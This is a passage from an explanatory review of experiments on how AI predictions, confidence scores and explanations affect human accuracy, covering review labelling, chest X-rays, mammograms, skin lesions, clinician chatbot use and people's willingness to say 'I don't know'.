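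The book reviews were divided the same way, with 24 correct labels in the confident half and 18 in the other, but the gain was only about 2 points. Bansal and colleagues found few book reviews that the model classified correctly and people found difficult, so *s* was small and workers had little to gain even from using the labels perfectly. Workers seem to have noticed this, as 30% said in written comments that they mostly ignored the AI on book reviews, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on LSAT questions. One book-review worker gave up on the AI's advice after it got two answers wrong. A beer-review worker got several reviews wrong alone and then followed Marvin "every time".

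Two things limit how far these results generalise. All the workers on a task saw the same cases, so the evidence on how they responded to wrong labels comes from eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. Workers also got feedback after each case, which gave them a chance to learn the AI's tendencies, a chance they would not have in many real decisions.

People and AI are no longer evenly matched on the LSAT, because reasoning models have completed the test without an error. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Bo, Wan and Anderson gave people a language model's help on LSAT reasoning questions. The help raised people's accuracy by 10%. But when the researchers made half of the model's answers wrong, the assisted people were 4% less accurate than the model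 alone.

### What a confidence figure adds to a label

Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the label without its confidence, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) examined confidence displays on a task where the AI was moderately more accurate than people. In this study, the income experiment mentioned earlier, assisted workers outperformed unaided ones but not the model.

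Here the AI's lead, *s* − *r*, was 10 points, and assisted workers gained 8. Workers who accepted a random 80% of the labels they disagreed with would have gained the same amount, so this result, unlike the one for beer reviews, is compatible with workers being unable to tell which labels were correct.

A high confidence figure can persuade people to accept a correct label they would otherwise have rejected. A low one can prompt them to rely on their own judgement, but this helps only if their judgement is better than the label on those cases. It probably was for the beer reviews, where the low-confidence labels were right 72% of the time and unaided workers were right on 82% of all reviews. But someone who guesses incomes with 65% accuracy should normally accept a label with 70% confidence, if that figure is accurate, even though 30% of such labels are wrong. Overruling the AI makes sense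 for them only when its confidence falls below about 65%, and perhaps not even then, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for the person.

The confidence score also has to be accurate. RoBERTa's raw scores did not match its accuracy well, which is a common problem with neural networks, so Bansal and colleagues used separate data to correct them before showing them to people. Even with well-corrected scores, some confident labels will be wrong, as one was in the confident half of the reviews, and people who follow a threshold will accept them.

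A 2024 experiment by some of the same researchers as the persuasion study offers a more direct comparison. Marusich and colleagues report that people made better decisions when they saw a classifier's prediction with information about its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone.

### What an explanation adds to a label

Bansal and colleagues tested adding several kinds of explanation to the label and the model's confidence. One highlighted the words that counted most towards the predicted answer. Another also highlighted words that counted towards the opposite answer, in a different colour, to encourage people to consider both. An "adaptive" version showed only the case for the label when the model was confident, and both sides when it was not. For the review tasks, one of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand, to see whether better explanations would help more.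 For the LSAT, where highlights made little sense, the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

None of these explanations made people significantly more accurate than the label with confidence did. On beer reviews, workers were right 88% of the time with highlights for the predicted answer and 89% without them. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an argument for the predicted answer made people more accurate when the label was correct and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the label was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers there had seen obvious mistakes and learned to be wary, but this is a guess made after seeing the results.

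The adaptive version led people to agree less with low-confidence labels, as intended, but it did not make them more accurate than the confidence figure alone. The explanation may have made people doubt a label without helping them find the right answer themselves. Workers still liked the hand-picked adaptive explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the label and its confidence.

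This seems to conflict with the fake-review experiment, where highlights raised accuracy by more than 10 points over the bare label. The AI's lead over the unaided person, *s* − *r*, may partly explain the difference. It was 36 points for Lai and Tan's reviews and 2 points for the beer reviews. When the lead is large, an explanation will look helpful even if it only persuades people to accept more labels. If it raises acceptance of correct and wrong labels by the same amount, the gain in accuracy is that amount multiplied by the lead. Accepting 10% more of the disputed labels would therefore add 3.6 points for Lai and Tan's reviews and 0.2 for the beer reviews. Lai and Tan's comparison group also had no indication of how good the model was, so an explanation had more room to increase trust.

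*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had no AI, a prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. According to the summary by Marusich and colleagues, adding the explanation did not make people more accurate than the prediction alone. There was also no evidence that it made them more confident in their decisions.

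### Persuasive explanations from a language model

Highlighted words are a crude explanation, and a language model can write a fluent argument instead. Marusich and colleagues tested whether this changes the result. They recruited 320 people through the online platform Prolific. Some predicted whether a person in American census data from the 1990s earned more than a certain income, and the others predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. The researchers generated the labels with GPT-4o in March 2025. It was right on about 72% to 76% of the census cases and 67% to 69% of the student cases.

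One group saw the prediction alone. The other groups also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and people could answer only once it was complete. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but average accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme style had a smaller one, perhaps because readers found it overdone.

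An exploratory analysis suggests why following the predictions more often did not help. People who saw the prediction alone followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones. The pattern was similar with the beer reviews, though the explanations here were full sentences from a much newer model. The extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to answer, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

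Of the 80 people who saw the prediction alone, 24 (30%) were more accurate than the AI on the cases they judged. The share was 31% with neutral explanations, 23% with somewhat persuasive ones and 24% with extremely persuasive ones, and these differences were not significant. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the people who beat the AI gained anything from its predictions.

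The 30% of people who beat GPT-4o may not have been reliably better than it, because chance alone could produce a similar figure. Suppose someone follows 16 of the 20 predictions and rejects four. Each rejection either gains or loses a correct answer, so this person beats the AI only if at least three of the four rejections are right. If each rejection has an even chance of being right, this person does no better than the AI on average but still beats it 31% of the time (5 cases out of 16).

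Newer models came out before the researchers finished collecting their data. The researchers ran the same prompts on some of them and compared the predictions and text with GPT-4o's. They do not expect that people would have responded very differently to the newer models, but they have not yet tested this with participants. They also have not yet tried explanations that people can question in a conversation.

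## Chest X-rays: specialists who gain almost nothing on average

The crowd workers who judged hotel reviews and census records had little training for the task and had no information about a case beyond what the model had. Radiologists have years of training, and they often have information the model lacks, such as why the patient came in. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first released in 2023, last revised in August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether an AI's predictions help radiologists. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, but the patient's clinical history did.

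### The experiment

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists judged past cases from a pool of 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each possible finding, they used a slider to rate how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual in the heart or the centre of the chest).

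The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding instead of a single label, and it uses only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before.

The study had four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. It can help explain an ambiguous image. For instance, a cloudy area may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

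The researchers used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same case twice.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case.
- 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it.

The results were similar in all three designs.

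Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists from another hospital. A finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave was above 50%.

### The AI beside the radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists using AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with the radiologist's scored 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities contained useful information that the AI's did not.

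How good the AI looks depends on who supplies the correct answers. It beat 78% of the radiologists when judged against the panel, but only 43% when the researchers replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, who had read the X-rays with the clinical history. The second comparison could overrate the participants if they share habits that the panel does not. Still, the drop is large, and it matters to anyone who wants the AI to decide some cases alone.

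### What each kind of information did

The table shows how far the radiologist's probability is from the AI's probability and from the panel's answer, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. A smaller distance from the panel's answer means the radiologist was more accurate.

| | Distance from the AI | Distance from the panel | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 0.212 | 0.226 | 154 seconds |
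| Change with AI | −0.040 | +0.003 (not significant) | +6 seconds |
| Change with history | −0.001 (not significant) | −0.009 | +8 seconds |

The radiologists moved their probabilities nearly a fifth of the way towards the AI's, but ended up no closer to the panel's answers. The margin of error is consistent with an improvement of about 2% at most. Seeing the clinical history brought them 4% closer, a small gain that shows they can use information the AI lacks. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

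The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when that probability was near zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure on their own and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. This is weaker evidence, because they grouped the readings by the radiologists' unassisted answers and then compared those same answers with the assisted ones. A radiologist who by chance gave an unusually good answer the first time will tend to do worse the second time, with or without an AI.

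For comparison, the researchers used a statistical model to calculate what an ideal user would have done with the same two opinions. Their figures imply that, averaged over all cases, this user would have cut the distance from the panel by about 0.08, or roughly a third. Part of that gain probably has little to do with the AI, because the model also corrects for radiologists whose probabilities are routinely too high or too low.

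### Two errors in using the prediction

Agarwal and colleagues infer that the radiologists made two mistakes. The first, which the paper calls automation neglect, was giving the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88. An ideal user would give each a weight of 1.

This mistake alone cannot explain why the AI sometimes did harm. A person who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, which is better than not adjusting it at all.

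The second mistake, a form of correlation neglect, is treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading when both come from the same image. On average, each of the two findings was present in about 15% of cases. An AI probability of 30% is twice that, so by itself it is a reason to worry. But if the radiologist has already noticed the faint shadow that led the AI to give 30%, and the AI usually gives 50% for shadows like this one, the 30% should be reassuring. A radiologist who treats it as a new warning will raise their estimate when they should lower it.

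The data fit this account. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average if they saw it than if they didn't, while the ideal user would have given lower ones. The researchers estimate that a person who makes this mistake would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the readings. Accuracy did fall in those readings.

The evidence that radiologists mistakenly treat the AI as independent is better than the evidence that they give it too little weight. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' unassisted probabilities for over- and underconfidence, the weights were almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologists' own reading. The model in which radiologists treat the AI as independent still fitted best by a wide margin. So the apparent neglect of the AI depends a good deal on taking the radiologists' stated probabilities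 at face value. The researchers also did not register this part of the analysis in advance. However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found underweighting in a separate experiment, where the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a precise probability.

### Why few cases would go to an assisted radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The choice can depend on the AI's probability, which is free, while a radiologist costs about $10 per case.

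Showing a radiologist the AI's probability is rarely the best choice. When the probability is near zero, seeing it helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does even better and costs less. When the probability is in the middle of the range, radiologists do better than the AI, but seeing the probability makes them do worse.

How many cases go to a person depends on the cost of missing a finding. For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If misses were costly enough, people would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of cases would lead to fewer errors and save about $4.90 per case compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case.

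These shares reflect how the radiologists actually used the AI's predictions. If they had correctly combined the predictions with their own judgments, nearly all the cases that needed a radiologist would have gone to one with AI assistance.

The calculation also treats each finding separately, but an X-ray may show several. If a radiologist still has to examine the image for one finding, letting the AI decide about another saves none of the radiologist's time. Radiologists might also read the remaining cases differently if they knew the AI had already handled the easy ones, but the experiment did not test this.

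### A gain of half a percentage point

The researchers published the radiologists' judgments as a data set called Collab-CXR. Martin (2026) analysed it in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, using all 227 radiologists and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. He counted a radiologist's answer as "present" if the stated probability was above 50%. By this measure, the radiologists were right 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of 0.52 percentage points.

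This looks slightly better than the main analysis, but it uses a different measure and a different set of findings. When Agarwal and colleagues pooled 13 of the 15 findings, the distance from the panel still did not shrink.

The 90% figure is also a weaker measure of the radiologists' skill than it seems, because most of the 15 findings are rare. Based on the frequencies that Agarwal and colleagues give, about 6% of the answers should be "present". Someone who always answered "absent" would therefore be right about 94% of the time, more often than the radiologists with or without help, but would miss every finding.

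For the same reason, a real clinical benefit could barely change this average. If radiologists caught seven more of every hundred findings that were present, and raised no more false alarms, their accuracy would rise by only about 0.4 points. Something like this may have happened. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) estimated how the AI changed the sensitivity of 140 of the radiologists, meaning the share of real findings each one reports. Averaged over the findings, the estimated changes were all gains, from 1.9% to 11.8%. The changes in specificity, the share of absent findings a reader correctly rules out, ranged from a loss of 4.0% to a gain of 3.1%.

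Small average effects also occur outside chest X-rays. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement with AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

### Who benefits most

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. If a hospital could identify these radiologists in advance, it could give the AI only to them.

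Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI. The radiologists' accuracy without the AI did not predict it either, which is surprising, since people who make more mistakes have more to gain.

They also showed that measuring a radiologist's skill and benefit on the same cases can give a misleading result. A radiologist who has bad luck on those cases will look weak, and will then seem to improve when the luck evens out. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more when the researchers measured both on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another.

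The results were clearer for laypeople. Martin describes an experiment by Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026) in which online participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. The less accurate participants gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate participants, those who were well calibrated, meaning that their average confidence matched their accuracy, gained more. Someone who is right 80% of the time but feels 95% sure on average is overconfident and will presumably reject advice they need.

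Martin, who is one of the authors of that study, looked for the same pattern among the radiologists:

| Compared with an average radiologist | Difference in gain from the AI |
|---|---|
| More accurate by one standard deviation, ignoring calibration | −0.34 points (*p* = 0.052) |
| More accurate by one standard deviation, equally well calibrated | −0.69 points (*p* = 0.005) |
| Better calibrated by one standard deviation, equally accurate | +0.49 points (*p* = 0.026) |

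The first row nearly repeats Yu and colleagues' result, a relationship too weak to be sure of. The relationship is stronger when calibration is included, because the more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated (Martin's coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7). Accurate radiologists have less room to improve, but good calibration helps people use the advice, so the two effects partly cancel when only one of these traits is measured.

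The pattern is not robust enough to use for choosing radiologists. In a sample of 140 meant to match Yu and colleagues' group, neither relationship was significant. The link with calibration also lost significance under two other measures of calibration. Martin's figures are correlations, so they do not show that teaching a radiologist to be better calibrated would increase the benefit.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) offers some experimental support for such teaching, though not with radiologists. The researchers calibrated one group's self-confidence, and that group's final answers were more accurate than both its first answers and the AI, which was right 75% of the time. A group without the calibration did not outperform the AI. But the calibrated group was already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestions, so better use of advice explains only part of its advantage.

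### From the laboratory to the hospital

The radiologists in the experiment used the AI for 30 to 120 readings. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in a US health system that introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious region marked.

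Radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans where it found no clot and 84% of those where it found one. In the first year they rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings. That rate fell to 12% by the second year and then levelled off.

If the radiologists in the laboratory really gave the AI too little weight, this may be people learning to trust a tool as they get used to it and see which alerts turn out to be right. Or they may have stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation, and the tool's interface also improved over the same period.

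How often radiologists agreed with the AI doesn't show whether their diagnoses became more accurate, because accuracy depends on which labels people follow as well as how many, as in Schoeffer and colleagues' example of ten labels. The hospital researchers took the diagnoses from the radiologists' own reports, so they had no separate record of which scans showed a clot. If 85 of every 100 flagged scans did, radiologists who rejected 30 of the flags would be right on 55 to 85 of the scans, and those who rejected 12 would be right on 73 to 97. The fall in rejections could therefore have accompanied either better or worse diagnoses.

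Radiologists can also agree with the AI equally often while using it very differently. Those who moved the cursor over 8% of its alerts and those who did so for 45% both agreed with its positive findings 81% of the time. The researchers suggest that the first group was bypassing the tool and the second was checking it closely. Those in between, who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts, agreed 91% of the time.

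Death rates among the patients stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the tool, although the number of scans rose by 16% and each radiologist's monthly count nearly doubled. This is some indirect evidence against a large increase in missed clots. But death rates depend on much besides the reading of one scan, so a modest change in accuracy in either direction might not noticeably change them.

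Follow-up scans are also hard to interpret. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not find, and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 54% of the later scans showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have worked in the meantime. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, and they are unlikely to be typical.

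### Should radiologists and AI work separately?

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for separate roles in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal, summarised their case in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said there. If that is so, a person who sees the prediction may either disregard it or lean on it too much, and it is safer to give the person and the AI different jobs. (He also has a commercial interest in the question, since he is involved in a company that, according to Radiology Today, is building AI systems to detect hundreds of findings in a scan.)

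Rajpurkar and Topol propose three arrangements:

- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- The hospital divides the cases, so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

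The X-ray experiment supports the third arrangement most directly, but there is a good case against relying on it. The radiologists had little practice with this AI, and the hospital study shows that people may treat a tool very differently after a year. Agarwal and colleagues call for research on whether training or experience would improve the results. If it did, then by their calculation assisted radiologists would be the better choice in most of the cases that need a person.

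Letting the AI decide alone means giving up the clinical history, the only kind of information that made the radiologists in the experiment more accurate. It also depends on the AI being better than most radiologists at the cases it takes, and that advantage shrank or disappeared when the participants' opinions replaced the panel's.

Assistance may also be worth having for the time it saves. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists took about 5.5 minutes to read an abnormal X-ray and submit a report on their own, and about 2.5 minutes when a newer AI model supplied its reasoning and a draft. Agarwal and colleagues found that reading was about 4% slower with AI, but their participants answered by moving sliders and wrote no report, so a draft could not have saved them time.

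## Mammograms, skin lesions and film questions: what a wrong label does

When a real model gets a case wrong, the case is often hard for people too, so a doctor who makes the same mistake might have made it without the AI. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing which labels will be wrong. Most of them are studying automation bias, one cause of overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*.

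### False ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

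| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to Inside Precision Medicine, correctly read fewer than half of the mammograms the AI had labelled wrongly.

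All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. If the rates in the middle column also apply to the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of those 40 mammograms, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, so the very experienced group caught just enough wrong suggestions to make up for the correct ones they rejected.

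The inexperienced group's 60-point gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the experiment had no readings without AI to separate the two. For example, someone who would be right half the time without AI would gain about 30 points from a right suggestion and lose about 30 from a wrong one.

The gap can also arise because the cases the model gets wrong are harder for people too. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, gave 69 physicians 12 chest X-rays each. They used a real model's predictions, but chose the X-rays so that a third of the predictions were wrong. Physicians who saw the label were right 64% of the time when it was correct and 27% when it was wrong, a gap of 37 points. Without any label, physicians were right on 45% of the X-rays the model got right and 24% of those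 it got wrong. That gap of 21 points is more than half the gap seen with the label. The wrong labels did no measurable harm, but the margins of error are wide, and accuracy on those X-rays was already so low that it had little room to fall.

### Wrong labels compared with no labels

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 did include unaided readings. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten people read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to be an abstract of the same study and reports that the readers worked for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The errors were ones the AI had really made, but they were far more common in the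 60-case test set than in normal practice. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers found to between five and six. Eye-tracking cameras recorded fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when readers had the AI. The differences were only about 4% to 6%, so less looking may not explain the whole drop.

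The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Of the normal mammograms on which the AI had marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. The tool displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured readers about a region that had worried them. In one example, the AI's marks scored 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

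*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that false alarms misled mainly inexperienced readers. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

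This protection from experience seems to conflict with the NHS readers' results. One possible reason is that experts can inspect and dismiss a false mark but have nothing specific to check when a mark is missing. That can't fully explain the conflict, though. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, misleading AI output on cancers nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents, but advanced residents who had finished a breast imaging rotation did as well as they did with accurate output.

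### Good and faulty advice on skin lesions

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, first measured the effect of good advice and then made some of the advice faulty. In their main experiment, 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, chose among seven diagnoses for images of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then again after seeing a neural network's output.

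When the display gave the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, about the same as the network's accuracy alone (76.9% on a sample of 600 images). Accuracy did not improve when the display gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or when it showed similar past images. Perhaps a single probability of malignancy is too coarse to help anyone choose among seven diagnoses.

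The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, and the experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 points on cases where they were unsure of their first answer but gained nothing where they were confident. Confidence was inferred from how quickly they had first answered.

A follow-up with 155 people included two images for which the researchers had rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Compared with their own first answers, the median participant gained 9.5 points with the genuine probabilities but lost 6.3 points with the rearranged ones. Every experience group did worse with the faulty advice than alone, including people with more than ten years of practice. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the trust people need to benefit from good advice also exposes them to harm when the advice is faulty.

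The participants had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the network's, which may have made wrong labels less harmful. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw the suggestion from the start.

### Doctors and flawed chatbot answers

Language models can give a doctor a wrong diagnosis in fluent, confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise such models. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases.

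Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Both groups had good advice in three of the six cases. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about twice as large, or roughly 29 points for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of them may never have seen the planted errors.

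Physicians in the trial did worse when the chatbot's answers were wrong than when they were right, and the training did not prevent this. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether they would have done better with no chatbot.

Two studies from 2026 did not alter the model's errors and also measured accuracy without AI. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases from a medical journal's quiz. Those who saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, which was right in 75% of cases, were 5.0 points more accurate than those without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who also saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. However, the model was slightly more accurate in that format (80%), and the advantage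 of the reasoning was no longer significant on cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

The format mattered more when the diagnosis was wrong. Radiologists gave the same wrong answer as the model 25% to 31% of the time when they saw a single diagnosis, and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. When the model listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, they agreed with a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Some would have made the same mistake alone, but that can hardly explain such a large difference between formats. Doctors use lists like this to help them consider alternatives, but here the list seems to have made the top answer more persuasive.

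Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. 46 physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 of their 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

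Physicians were less likely to keep a correct answer when they thought at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their answer in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported CORA. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which sources looked convincing. Physicians who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read the sources more generously.

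### Film questions and "I don't know"

In all these experiments people had to give an answer. Outside the laboratory they can often decline, and seeing an AI's label may affect that choice too. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

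The researchers chose details that text on the internet rarely mentions, and a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got them right, though all three failed on the hardest one. In the first experiment, people could query Step 3.5 Flash live. In the others, they saw its stored answers, which appeared on request in the first replication and in experiments 2 and 3, and automatically in experiment 4.

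| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, automatic | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

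The first experiment and its replication measured only how often people declined. The rate was 36% without AI and 6% with it in the first experiment, and 44% and 3% in the replication.

Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Because the AI's label was always wrong, it couldn't correct any mistakes, so in the accounting formula *s* is zero and *r* is the unaided accuracy. The 18.3-point fall then implies a *w* of about 0.67, meaning that people gave up about two-thirds of the correct answers they would otherwise have given.

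Accuracy alone understates the change, because a wrong answer and an "I don't know" lower it equally. In the unpaid groups of experiment 4, wrong answers rose from about 38% of responses without AI to 92% with it. In experiment 2, where the researchers asked people how confident they were, unpaid participants averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

The paid groups earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Payment led people to request the AI's advice less often (in experiment 3, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and made those with AI more accurate. It also made them somewhat more willing to decline in experiments 3 and 4, which repeated the payment rule at every question. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but they did not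 find this in any of the three experiments.

Paying participants recovered only a small part of the accuracy they lost with the AI. At the rates in the table, a paid participant in experiment 3 would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. Larger sums might have improved accuracy more.

The five experiments did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. Answering more questions would often be sensible in that case. All five used the same six questions.

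### The error rate at which a display does harm

How much wrong labels matter overall depends on how common they are. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *g* the accuracy that people gain on average when the label is right, and *h* the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. Then:

Gain over the human alone = (1 − *e*)·*g* − *e·h*

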